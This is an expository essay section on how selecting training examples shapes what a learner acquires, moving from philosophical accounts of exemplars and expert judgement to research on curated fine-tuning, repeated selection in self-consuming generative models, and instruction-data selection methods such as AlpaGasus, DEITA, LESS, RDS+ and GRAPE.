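Not everyone's admiration fades when they learn facts that should weaken it, and Zagzebski herself says that admiration needs to be educated through the reactions of others. She makes a good case that nobody needs a theory to pick out exemplars. But a well-educated disposition to admire looks very much like the good judgement that a selector must have on the competence reading.

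### A machine that learns from those it admires

Engineers who want to build exemplarism into a machine have to say where this disposition comes from. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, wrote a version of Zagzebski's theory in formal logic. In their model, agent a admires an action by agent b if a is pleased and believes that b is someone else, that b has performed the action, and that the action was good. An action is good if its total utility ν is above zero:

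ν = Σ (utility of the states the action starts − utility of the states it ends), summed over every later moment up to a fixed horizon

An agent becomes an exemplar for the learner once its actions have triggered the learner's admiration n times. The learner then infers the exemplar's traits by generalising over several occasions. A trait pairs a type of situation with a type of action. For example, if the exemplar is honest when talking with Jack and when talking with Jill, the learner infers the trait of being honest when talking with anyone. The learner adopts the trait and acts on it from then on.

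The researchers tested the model in a small simulated market. The learner watched a seller truthfully describe two items, one new and one old. It acquired a form of honesty, and when asked about a further item, it answered accurately. The software took 3.6 seconds to derive that answer.

The model depends on whoever sets it up to supply the judgement of what is good. The learner can tell good actions from bad only by the utility function, and Govindarajulu and colleagues leave the nature and source of that function to future work. They also take being pleased as a primitive notion. Their simulation shows that a program can extract a rule from an exemplar's conduct, but the learner did not have to identify the exemplar because they told it that the seller was one. Under their definition, the learner adopts any trait it believes an exemplar has, whether or not that trait contributed to the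 admiration. If the honest seller had also insulted every customer, the learner would have taken up the insults too.

### The teacher's judgement and the learner's

It may not matter that somebody has to supply the judgement, as long as the learner doesn't have to. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts, and considers the objection that anyone who does just acts must already be just. He replies that a person can write something grammatical by chance or at another's prompting without yet knowing grammar. Virtue requires still more, because a just person knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character. A child can return a borrowed toy because his mother tells him to without meeting any of these conditions.

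Myles Burnyeat's essay *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good* (1980) draws on Aristotle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing why. On Burnyeat's reading, a good upbringing first gives the learner "the that", a grasp of which acts are noble or just. He learns this by doing such acts under guidance and coming to enjoy them, so practice teaches him something about value as well as forming a habit. Only then can he benefit from ethical argument, which supplies "the because", an understanding of why those acts are noble or just.

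Aristotle's account explains how a learner without judgement can benefit from good examples, but it assumes a parent or a city that already knows which acts to prescribe. It therefore does not explain how selectors recognise good examples. This is not a problem for the advice team if its members are good judges of advice, since the objection then amounts to saying that teachers should know their subject. The objection becomes serious if the team hopes that the model will learn to judge matters on which the team itself is a beginner. The comparison is also incomplete because Aristotle's pupil learns partly through pleasure and shame. Experiments are needed to determine whether a learner trained on chosen answers picks up the reasons for the conduct or only the conduct itself.

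Kant denies that examples can supply the moral law, but in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) he argues that practice with examples sharpens judgement, the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. Rules cannot teach this ability, because a person would need judgement to apply those rules too. A doctor or a judge may therefore know many excellent rules and still misapply them to a particular patient or case. But Kant also considers examples dangerous, because they seldom match a rule exactly and they accustom people to using rules as formulas instead of understanding them.

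This argument is a stronger objection to the theory reading than Geach's. Even if the team had a complete and correct theory of good advice, it would still need judgement to decide what the theory implied about the woman and her colleague. The argument is also consistent with what Kant says in the *Groundwork*, because the principle comes from reason and examples train people to apply it. But he thinks judgement is partly a natural talent, which no school can give to someone who lacks it.

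Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a problem for teaching by example even when the teacher's judgement is perfect. A pupil has learned to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and has done exercises up to 1,000. When his teacher asks him to continue, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008. She protests, and he says that he went on in the same way. Every example she gave him fits the rule "add 2" and also fits the rule "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". However many examples she adds, some other rule will also fit them.

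The example of the honest seller has the same problem. The seller's honesty towards Jack and Jill fits both the rule "be honest with everyone" and the rule "be honest with people whose names begin with J". Govindarajulu and colleagues' program learns the first rule because its designers gave it a language and a method of generalising that favour that rule. Zagzebski's "people like that" is ambiguous in the same way, because any two people are alike in countless respects.

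Wittgenstein says that when he teaches by examples and practice, he communicates no less than he knows himself. A written rule would not help the pupil, who could misunderstand that too. A few examples are usually enough because people share natural reactions and training, and so go on in the same way. If Wittgenstein is right, a folder of a hundred replies might be as full an explanation of good advice as anyone could give Socrates. But it would work only for a reader who found the same similarities natural, and the selector cannot put that sense of similarity into the folder.

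### Choosing an expert without being one

A team that doubts its own judgement can look for someone better, but it then has to recognise that person. Alvin Goldman's paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two people who both claim expertise and disagree. He describes five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

1. The arguments the two give, and how well each answers the other.
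2. Whether other experts agree with them.
3. What people who assess experts think of them, including their qualifications.
4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their past record.

Goldman does not think all of these work equally well. A novice who cannot follow an argument may still notice that one speaker answers every objection while the other avoids them, but a quick talker can give that impression without being right. Agreement adds little, however many supporters there are, if they only repeat what a leader tells them. A past record is more useful, because a novice can sometimes check a claim that only an expert could have made in advance. For example, someone who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still check an expert's prediction by watching the sky that day.

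If two counsellors disagree about the dishonest colleague, the team can find out whether one has a financial interest in the firm, and whether the other has considered the sick child at all. Their records are harder to assess. The team can ask earlier clients whether they regretted following the advice, and widespread regret is some evidence against a counsellor. But a client may regret an honest act that ended a friendship, or feel no regret about a successful lie, so the team has to judge which outcomes were good before it can score the record. Sarah McGrath argued in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008) that we can't check moral experts independently in the way we can check forecasters against the weather. The team can still detect carelessness, bias and ignorance of fact, which account for a good deal of bad advice.

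David Hume proposed a similar way to find good critics in his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He says the standard of beauty is the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. To explain delicacy, he retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and praise it, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The others laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume remarks that the men's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the barrel, though harder to prove.

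Hume's account has been called circular, because good works are those that good critics approve, and we seem to need good works to find the critics. Peter Kivy replied in 1967 that we can recognise some of the five qualities outside the arts. We can tell whether a person reasons well or is prejudiced without knowing which poems are good. Similarly, the team could look for readers who notice details in the letters, have long experience with people in trouble, and have no stake in the outcome. This avoids the circle, but it doesn't prove that people with these qualifications give good advice, as the key found in the barrel proved Hume's wine tasters right.

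Hume also accepts that true judges will sometimes disagree without either being at fault. He says a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that it would be pointless to argue him out of it. He is less accommodating about morals, and thinks a person who is confident of her moral standard is right to refuse to suspend it for the sake of a poet. If two counsellors with every qualification disagree about whether the woman should report her colleague, the team cannot attribute their disagreement to age or temperament, because she has to either report the colleague or not.

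## What does selection change in what is learned?

When two well-qualified counsellors disagree about a reply, the team still has to keep it or discard it. Training treats that decision as a reward of one or zero. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that behaviour cloning on the kept replies indirectly maximises this reward. By choosing good examples to show the model, the team also trains it to write whatever the team would keep.

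### From a filter to a reward

Let μ(y) be the probability that the original model writes reply y, and π(y) the probability that the learner writes it. Let R(y) be 1 if the team would keep the reply and 0 if it would not. The learner's average reward is then the share of its replies that the team would keep:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y), summed over all possible replies

The team has no replies from the finished learner, only drafts from the original model. It can still express J in terms of the drafts, by weighting each one by how much likelier the learner is to write it than the original model was:

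J(π) = Σ μ(y) × [π(y) / μ(y)] × R(y)

The ratio in square brackets is called an importance weight. The two μ(y) factors cancel, so J is unchanged, provided the original model could have written anything the learner might write.

The next step uses the fact that every positive number x is at least 1 + log x. Putting the importance weight in place of x gives

J(π) ≥ Σ μ(y) R(y) [1 + log π(y) − log μ(y)]

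Only log π(y) depends on the learner, and R(y) removes every discarded reply from the sum. So

J(π) ≥ c × (the average of log π(y) over the kept replies) + a constant

where c is the share of drafts the team keeps, here one tenth. With its sign reversed, that average is the behaviour cloning loss from the first section, divided by the number of replies. Lowering the loss on the hundred replies therefore raises a floor under the share of the learner's replies that the team would keep. Qin and Springenberg took the bound from older work on reinforcement learning, which is training that tries to raise the average reward directly.

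The same derivation works for grades. If the team sorts its drafts by quality and sets three thresholds, a draft's reward is the number of thresholds it passes, and a draft that passes all three counts three times in training.

The derivation would hold just as well if the team kept replies for their length.

### When the bound is loose

At the start of training, the learner is a copy of the original model. Every importance weight is 1, and since 1 + log 1 is also 1, the floor equals J. As the learner moves away from the original model, the gap between J and the floor grows. Suppose training succeeds and the learner writes only replies that the team would keep, each ten times as likely as before. J has then risen from 0.1 to 1, but the floor has risen only to 0.1 × (1 + log 10), or about 0.33.

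In this case the gap does no harm, because the learner with the highest floor also has the highest J. The gap matters when the same output sometimes passes the filter and sometimes fails. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers, where the right one always gives a reward of 1 and the left one does so half the time. If someone pulls each equally often and keeps only the rewarded pulls, the kept data contain two right pulls for every left one. A learner trained on them pulls right two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average, which is more than the 3/4 from pulling at random but less than the 1 from always pulling right. The kept pulls do not show how often the left lever failed. A reader who passes a glib reply when she is tired and rejects it when she is fresh creates the same problem for the advice team.

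Qin and Springenberg's remedy is to multiply each kept example's term in the loss by q(y)/μ(y), where q is a slightly out-of-date copy of the learner. The lower bound then gets closer to J as q approaches the learner. In the lever example, once the learner favours the right lever, the right pulls get more weight, so it favours that lever more, until it never pulls the left one. They point out that the policy has collapsed to a single action, which happens to be the correct one here.

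The weights can also become very large with text, because a reply's weight is the product of its words' ratios. If the learner gives each word of a 200-word reply a probability 10% higher than the original model did, the weight is about 190 million, and the other 99 replies hardly count. Qin and Springenberg therefore limit the weights, which loses some of the tightness they wanted.

Qin and Springenberg tried the method on 1,000 worked solutions that other researchers had selected from 59,000 candidate questions. The model trained with the method solved 66.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions, a difference of three problems out of 30. On a larger set of 500 problems, the scores were 94.8% with the method and 94.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. They had no access to the model that wrote the solutions,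 so they used their own starting model to approximate μ. In simulated control tasks, adding the weights to a method that already used quality grades brought mostly small gains. The theory clearly explains what ordinary filtering leaves out, but these results are weak evidence that the weighting recovers much of it.

A more obvious way to use the team's other verdicts would be to train the model away from the 900 discarded drafts. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* why reversing the sign of those drafts' terms in the training objective fails. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing a discarded reply's probability towards zero, which eventually wrecks the model. Training on kept replies alone is stable because its objective has a maximum, but it holds the learner close to whatever wrote the drafts, which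 limits its progress until someone generates new ones. Le Roux and colleagues scale each discarded answer's influence by π(y)/μ(y), the learner's probability of giving that answer divided by the probability under the model that wrote it, capped at one. The influence therefore shrinks as the learner stops producing such answers. They report better results on mathematics problems when the learner used right and wrong answers together.

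### Selecting again from the learner's own outputs

Once a team has gained all it can from one round of filtering, it can have the trained model write new drafts, select from those and train again. Developers do this using automatic tests to select drafts, for instance. Suppose that 30% of the first drafts are good, that the team keeps 80% of the good drafts and 20% of the bad ones in each round, and that the learner reproduces the mix of kept drafts exactly. Of 1,000 first drafts, 300 are good, and the team keeps 240 of them along with 140 of the 700 bad ones. The good share is now 240 out of 380, or 63%. It rises to 87% after a second round and 96% after a third.

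Each round multiplies the odds of a good reply by four, because the team is four times as likely to keep a good reply as a bad one. The team misjudges one reply in five in every round, but after three rounds only about one in 28 of the learner's replies is bad. On these assumptions, a selector with mediocre judgement can train a learner that gives good replies more often than the selector judges replies correctly.

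Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study repeated selection in general. They had in mind image generators that offer a user four pictures and enlarge the one she picks, since the enlarged pictures end up in datasets that developers use to train later models. In their model, the selector sees K outputs and picks one, with a probability that depends on a reward r:

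P(pick xₖ) = exp(r(xₖ)) / [exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K))]

A better output is likelier to win but may lose. The next model trains only on the winners, and the researchers assume that it reproduces their distribution perfectly. They then prove that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

[(K − 1) / K] × (variance of exp(r)) / (highest value of exp(r))

The variance measures how much the current outputs differ in reward. If they all score the same, selection can't change the average reward. If they differ widely, selection raises the average quickly, but it also removes the low-scoring outputs, which leaves less variance for the next round.

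The example with the good and bad replies follows this pattern. For large K, picking one of K multiplies each output's probability by its exp(r) divided by the average exp(r), so a filter's keep rate corresponds to exp(r). The team would keep 38% of the original model's drafts, then 58% of the learner's drafts after one round, 72% after two and 78% after three. The share kept can never exceed 80%, the rate at which the filter keeps good replies.

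The formula for large K also shows how repeated selection relates to preference training, the usual way of fitting a chat model to human tastes. There, developers train a reward model on people's comparisons between outputs and then adjust the language model to maximise

(average reward) − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved and β sets the penalty for moving them. The best solution multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. After t rounds of selection, each output's starting probability has been multiplied by exp(r) t times, which makes exp(t × r), again with rescaling. The two are the same when β = 1/t. Ten rounds of picking favourites therefore have the same effect as preference training with a penalty of 0.1, although nobody has written down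 a reward or set a penalty. People who enlarge the pictures they like are doing preference training for whoever trains on those pictures next.

A penalty that shrinks with every round eventually stops restraining the model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that in the long run only the outputs with the highest reward survive, in their original proportions to one another, so even a slight preference eventually eliminates the less preferred output. Suppose that half the replies to the woman with the dishonest colleague advise her to speak to him first and half advise her to report him at once, and that both are defensible. If readers comparing one of each prefer the first kind 55% of the time, it makes up 88% of the replies after ten rounds and 98% after twenty.

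Ferbach and colleagues also ran the process on a model that generates small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. In each round the model generated 50,000 images and the selector kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model was producing almost nothing but aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, the reward was the probability the classifier gave to the most likely class for each image. The classifier was surer about some classes than others, and the proportions grew more and more unequal. This result is more worrying than the first because the reward was not meant to favour any class.

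Mixing fresh reference data, such as real photographs, into every round slows this down. In the confidence experiment, a mixture that was two-thirds real photographs kept the classes roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues prove that when one output is selected from every K, the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data as long as selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set. If the advice team picked one draft in five and selected replies were a tenth of its training data, no reply could ever become more than 1.8 times as likely as it was in the reference data, so the guarantee helps only if those data are good.

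### Errors that wash out and errors that compound

In the example where the good share reached 96%, the team was equally likely to let through any bad reply. Real readers' mistakes are more predictable. Suppose that 30% of the draft replies are good, 60% are plainly bad, and 10% are bad but plausible, such as a warm and fluent letter that overlooks what will happen to the woman if someone finds out she knew. The team keeps 80% of the good replies, 20% of the plainly bad ones, and 90% of the bad but plausible ones, which it likes slightly better than the good ones. The learner again reproduces the mix of kept replies exactly.

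| Rounds of selection | Good | Plainly bad | Plausible but bad | Share the team would keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 45% |
| 1 | 53% | 27% | 20% | 66% |
| 2 | 65% | 8% | 27% | 78% |
| 3 | 66% | 2% | 32% | 82% |
| 4 | 65% | 1% | 35% | 83% |
| 10 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 85% |
| 20 | 22% | 0% | 78% | 88% |

The replies improve for three rounds because selection mainly removes the plainly bad ones. The share of good replies grows only while the team keeps them at a higher rate than the average reply. The team keeps 80% of good replies, so once the average rate passes 80%, their share falls with every further round. The team keeps 90% of plausible replies, so each round multiplies the ratio of plausible to good replies by 90/80, or 1.125. This change is hard to notice in one round, but over twenty rounds the ratio grows more than tenfold.

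The team would have trouble noticing the decline because the share of replies it would keep rises in every round. A more powerful method of maximising the reward would make things worse, because the policy that gets the highest reward from this selector writes only plausible bad replies, and importance weighting pushes the learner towards that policy.

So errors in selection compound over repeated rounds only if they are systematic. An error is unsystematic if it falls on good and bad replies regardless of their kind, as when a reader is tired or clicks the wrong button. Such errors slow improvement without changing its direction, as long as the team still keeps good replies more often than any kind of bad one. A blind spot that all the readers share favours the same kind of reply every time. For the competence reading of the circularity objection, this means that what a selector gets wrong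 matters more than how often. A team could judge 95% of drafts correctly and still train a bad adviser after enough rounds, if the other 5% all had the same appealing fault.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a similar case in which some of the selectors are saboteurs hired by a rival company. They prove that the users' average reward still rises if the saboteurs' preferences vary together with the users' across the model's current outputs. If the preferences are opposed, the proof no longer holds and the average may fall. Because the condition depends on the current outputs, it can hold at first and fail later. The advice team's verdicts likewise agree with quality while there are plainly bad replies to reject, but conflict with it once those are gone.

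In their main experiment, Wei and Zhang used the same ten classes of photograph and assumed that users liked aeroplanes best, cars second, and so on down to lorries. They then reversed a fifth of the comparisons between images. When they chose the fifth at random, the model still produced a reasonable share of aeroplanes and cars, although results varied widely between runs. When an algorithm chose the same number of comparisons to do the most damage, the model ended up producing mostly the classes that users liked least. After a single round the damage looked modest, with an average reward of about 6.4 under honest selection and between 5.5 and 5.6 under the targeted attacks. Adding real photographs moved the classes back towards their original proportions but did not make the model match users' preferences.

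### When selection changes the selector

All these results assume that the selector's preferences stay the same, but a selector who has read thousands of warm, fluent replies may come to think that good advice sounds like that. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this effect in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. After each round, users' preferences move a small step towards the average of the generative model's current output, and the next round of selection uses the new preferences.

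If a model trains only on selected outputs, any distinct kind of output can provably take over for good, as long as it starts with a big enough lead in both the model's outputs and the users' preferences. The users' favourite wins if their preferences are fixed, but if preferences shift, an output can become the favourite because it was common early on. Saying that people prefer the result is then no longer a defence of it, because the process helped to produce that preference.

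In an experiment with the ten classes of photograph, users who began by preferring aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes in the model's outputs from about 10% to over 95% in twenty rounds. When users began by preferring cats, the outputs shifted to cats instead. But users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's outputs in each round, so the original preference still had more than four-fifths of the weight at the end. Fixed preferences would have led to much the same result, as they did for Ferbach and colleagues. The experiment confirms that the starting point matters, but the claim about shifting preferences is supported mainly by the proof.

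When nine-tenths of the training data were ordinary photographs, the classes stayed close to equal whichever preference the users began with. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data leads to the same outcome from any starting point, but with the experiment's settings, their proof would allow only about one selected output in every ten billion training examples. It therefore does not explain why the classes stayed close to equal when one example in ten was a selected output.

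They also chose the reference data to stop four of the classes from disappearing. With a mix weighted towards those classes, each stayed above the 8% target after twenty rounds, even though two-thirds of the training data were selected outputs. With an equal mix of all ten classes, all four fell below the target when only half of the data were selected outputs. Weighting the mix required someone to name the four classes first. To protect its model in the same way, the advice team would have to decide which kinds of reply the model must keep producing before its readers' preferences had time to shift.

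## How are examples chosen for language models?

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched 5.8 million prompts and answers, too many for anyone to read. With pools of that size, developers compute a score for each example and keep the highest scorers. Researchers usually test a score by training one model on the examples it picks and another on the same number drawn at random. Random selection requires no judgement about individual examples, so a score that doesn't produce a better model isn't worth computing.

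### Grading by a strong model

The most direct substitute for a human reader is another language model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, started from Alpaca, a set of 52,002 prompts with answers written by an OpenAI model. They asked ChatGPT to grade the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5, and kept an example x if its grade G(x) met the condition

G(x) ≥ 4.5

The filter kept 9,229 examples. GPT-4 rated the answers of a model trained on them above those of a model trained on 9,000 random examples and a model trained on the whole set. Three people also compared the filtered model with the full-set model on 160 prompts. They preferred the filtered model on 63 and the full-set model on 33, and the rest were ties. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the filtered model scored 38.8%, above the random model's 36.9% but below the full-set model's 40.9%. The filter seems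 to have removed some examples that would have helped.

ChatGPT graded the examples, but the researchers chose accuracy as the criterion and set the passing score at 4.5. When they lowered it to 4.0, 39,000 examples passed, and the resulting model beat the model trained on the full set on only two of four test sets. The grader also has to be able to identify accurate answers, so the competence reading of the circularity objection applies to ChatGPT as much as to a human reader. Accuracy would be a poor criterion for the letter about the falsified expenses, since a reply can be entirely accurate and still be heartless.

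Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, tried the same kind of grading and found that it did worse than random selection. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten, a model trained on 6,000 of the examples ChatGPT graded highest scored 5.61, and one trained on 6,000 random examples scored 5.84. One problem was that ChatGPT gave most examples similar grades when it saw them one at a time.

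Their own method, DEITA, makes the grader compare. They took 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt five times, making it more complex each time, and then rank the six versions side by side. They did the same with the answers, asking for more helpful, relevant, detailed and creative ones. From these rankings they trained a small model to predict a complexity score c for any prompt and a quality score q for any answer, and sorted the pool by

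s = c × q

Because the researchers multiplied the two scores, a hard prompt with a mediocre answer (5 × 3 = 15) can outrank an easy prompt with a very good one (2 × 6 = 12). Finally, they went down the sorted list and skipped any example too similar to one they had already taken. The 6,000 examples they chose gave a score of 6.46, against 5.84 for random choice. The scorer can rate millions of examples with little computation, but it learned to rate quality from ChatGPT's judgements, which were based on the researchers' description of a better answer.

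### Difficulty for the learner

A grade says nothing about whether the learner needs the example. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, therefore had the learner do the scoring. They first trained it briefly on 1,000 varied examples so that it had some idea of how to follow a prompt. Then they measured its average loss per word on each answer A, once with the prompt Q in front of it and once without, and called the ratio the instruction-following difficulty:

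IFD(Q, A) = loss(A | Q) / loss(A)

Suppose a reply has an average loss of 2.0 without the letter it answers. If including the letter lowers the loss to 0.8, the ratio is 0.4, and the model can already use the letter fairly well to predict the reply. If the loss falls only to 1.8, the ratio is 0.9 and the model has more to learn. A ratio above 1 means that the letter made the reply harder to predict, so the two probably don't belong together. The method discards such pairs and keeps those with the highest ratios below 1.

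Three human judges compared a model trained on 5% of Alpaca, chosen in this way, with one trained on the full set. The 5% model won 49 of 100 comparisons and lost 26. Models trained on a random 5% did worse than the full-set model.

This method doesn't require a judgement about which answers are good, but it relies on the answers in the pool being good already. A wrong answer is also hard to predict, and so is a reply vague enough to suit any letter. The letter barely helps to predict such a reply, so its ratio is close to 1 and it ranks near the top. Liu and colleagues' tests suggest that this matters. On a pool of fairly good data, models trained on examples chosen by instruction-following difficulty scored 5.91 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 for random choice. On a pool with more poor examples, they scored 2.46, compared with 4.93 for random choice.

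### Similarity to a target

Other methods begin with a few examples of the task that the model should become good at, the target set, and search the pool for examples that would help with it. *LESS* (2024) does this with gradients. The gradient of an example gives the direction in which to move the model's parameters to lower the loss on that example. If training on a pool example z moves the parameters in nearly the direction that a target example v calls for, then training on z should lower the loss on v as well. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) sets out the procedure in three steps:

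1. Train a small add-on to the model on a random part of the pool, and save a copy after each pass through the data.
2. For every saved copy, compute the gradient of each target example and the update that each pool example would cause, and compress both to a manageable length.
3. Compare the two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they agree exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

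The score is then

score(z, v) = the average over saved copies t of cos(uₜ(z), gₜ(v))

where uₜ(z) is the update from the pool example and gₜ(v) the gradient of the target example. The warm-up in step 1 matters. In *LESS*, selection with gradients from the untrained base model led to 46.7% on MMLU, and a warm-up on 5% of the data raised this to 50.2%.

When Ivison and colleagues chose 10,000 examples from 200,000 for each of seven tasks, LESS averaged 44.2 and a random draw balanced across the pool's sources averaged 42.2. They did not run LESS on all 5.8 million examples because computing gradients for the whole pool three times was beyond their budget.

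Their preferred method, RDS+, compares the texts themselves. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. If hᵢ is the model's internal state at word i of a text with L words, then

embedding = Σ wᵢhᵢ, with wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

The weights in a three-word text are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Later words count for more because the model processes text from left to right, so its state at a later word reflects more of the text. The method then cycles through the target examples, adding the closest unused pool example for each, until the set is full. When the researchers averaged the scores across tasks instead of cycling through the tasks, performance fell from 50.9 to 47.9. Maths examples had higher similarities throughout and would have crowded out the rest.

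RDS+ scored 50.9 when it selected 326,000 examples out of 5.8 million for all seven tasks at once. A balanced random sample of the same size scored 47.5, and the mixture that people had put together for an existing model, TÜLU 2, scored 49.5. Training on the entire pool gave almost exactly the same result as training on the 6% that RDS+ selected.

Later work has not confirmed that embeddings are generally better than gradients. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, sorted a pool into tenths by distance from the target set and trained a model on 500 examples from each tenth. When they measured distance with LESS gradients, closer examples reliably gave a lower loss on the target set. When they used embeddings, distance was only weakly related to loss. Yet on four of five tasks, examples from the closest tenth by an ordinary sentence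 embedding gave better test results than those from the closest tenth by gradients, despite a much higher loss. With a newer pool, both kinds of embedding matched or beat gradients on the tests. The best method appears to depend on the pool, the task and the number of examples.

### Choosing the target

All of these methods select examples that resemble, or would help with, examples somebody has already accepted. They don't assess whether each new example is good, which can greatly reduce the amount of judging people have to do. For a test of school mathematics, Ivison and colleagues used eight worked problems as the target set. Training on the 10,000 examples that RDS+ selected from the full pool brought the model's score to 33.9%, compared with about 17% for random draws of the same size. The advice team could do something similar by agreeing on ten model replies and using a program to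 search for more examples. The team could then spend an afternoon discussing each of the ten, which wouldn't be possible with a thousand.

But a mistake in choosing the target affects every example the program selects. In another experiment, Ivison and colleagues chose 939,000 examples from a different pool and changed only the target set. With examples of the seven test tasks as the target, the average score was 76.1. With Arena Hard, a collection of difficult requests to chatbots, it was 67.3, well below the 74.7 of a random draw. Switching to Arena Hard raised the model's score on open-ended chat from 80.2 to 84.5, but lowered its score on answering questions in several languages from 72.1 to 49.4. On the earlier pool, the Arena Hard target had worked almost as well as the test tasks did.

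Nayak and colleagues show in a theorem where this risk comes from. In simplified form, it reads

test loss ≤ distance(selected set, target set) + distance(target set, test set) + training loss + other terms

Selection can reduce the distance between the selected set and the target set, but whoever chose the target has already fixed the distance between the target set and the test set. The theorem assumes a simpler kind of loss than language models have, so it can guide reasoning about them but can't guarantee that the same holds. The Arena Hard result fits the theorem well.

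The advice team's test set consists of letters that people have not sent yet. Similarity is also a weaker guide for advice than for arithmetic. A reply telling the woman to report her colleague and one telling her to blackmail him could share a subject, a tone and most of their vocabulary, so an embedding may well place them close together.

### Fit to the learner's own distribution

Often a pool holds several acceptable answers to the same prompt, and the selector has to pick one. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, propose taking the answer that the untrained learner was already most likely to give. Their method, GRAPE, computes π₀(y | x), the probability that the base model assigns to each candidate answer y to the prompt x, and keeps

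y* = the candidate with the highest π₀(y | x)

Some researchers reason that training a model on an answer very different from what it would normally write changes the model a lot, and that a small training set can damage what the model learned from a vast amount of text.

A controlled test of GRAPE, a method that selects the answers that best fit the model being trained, used valid answers from several models to about 80,000 problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.7 after training on the best-fitting answers and 42.9 after training on answers from the strongest model in the group. The gap was smaller for Llama 3.1-8B, which averaged 41.5 and 38.8. In another test, GRAPE selected from existing answers to 350,000 prompts in public datasets, each with more than one answer. Llama 3.1-8B scored 35.9 after training on those selections, compared with 32.8 when the answer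 to each prompt was picked at random.

Instruction-following difficulty selects prompts that the learner finds hard, while GRAPE takes the prompts as given and selects answers that the learner finds easy, so the two methods don't conflict. A team could use both by picking the letters its model handles worst and, for each, the sound reply closest to how the model already writes.

The answers still have to be sound. GRAPE chooses the answer that is most probable under the base model, which may be a glib one. Answer checks removed this risk in the controlled test, and other people's earlier choices reduced it in the public datasets. Answers can also fit the model too closely. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B on answers from an already trained copy of itself, it averaged 29.4, compared with 36.8 when trained on the original dataset. They attribute the lower score to a loss of variety.

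### Random draws and long answers

Simple baselines have outperformed many of these methods. Ivison and colleagues found that when 326,000 examples were selected, only RDS+ and one other embedding method beat a balanced random draw. Selecting by instruction-following difficulty gave an average score of 35.7, compared with 47.5 for the draw. It beat the draw on open-ended chat, by 57.4 to 43.2, but scored 17.0 on a reading test where the draw scored 87.9. Several of the selection scores were less useful with a larger pool, perhaps because it contains more odd examples that happen to score well. Even careful human selection can do worse than a random draw. The official mixture for TÜLU 3, a later model, averaged 73.3, while a random draw from the pool behind it averaged 74.7. Xia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they repeated several selection methods at scale in 2025, according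 to *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026).

A random draw does well partly because it preserves the pool's coverage, whereas taking the top of a ranking collects extremes. Liu and colleagues found, for instance, that the answers a model predicted worst were mostly very short. Any advantage over random selection also depends on the number of examples chosen. Nayak and colleagues saw it shrink as they went from 500 examples to 10,000, and it must vanish when the whole pool is selected, because every method then chooses the same set.

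Drawing examples at random also involves judgement. Somebody collected the datasets in the pool because they looked worth having, and a model trained on a thousand random examples from the whole internet would make a poor assistant. A balanced draw also depends on how somebody divided the pool into sources.

Papers on newer methods do report gains, though mostly modest ones. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compared its method with seven others and a random draw, each choosing 10,000 examples, and reported that its average scores were about 1% to 3% higher than those of the best alternative. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) improved on RDS+ by about 1.4 to 1.5 points. The case for selection is stronger when the examples are meant to improve a specific task. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) found that choosing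 a good method could lower the loss on a target task as much as doubling the number of examples. In each case, the researchers who ran the comparison had developed one of the methods being compared.

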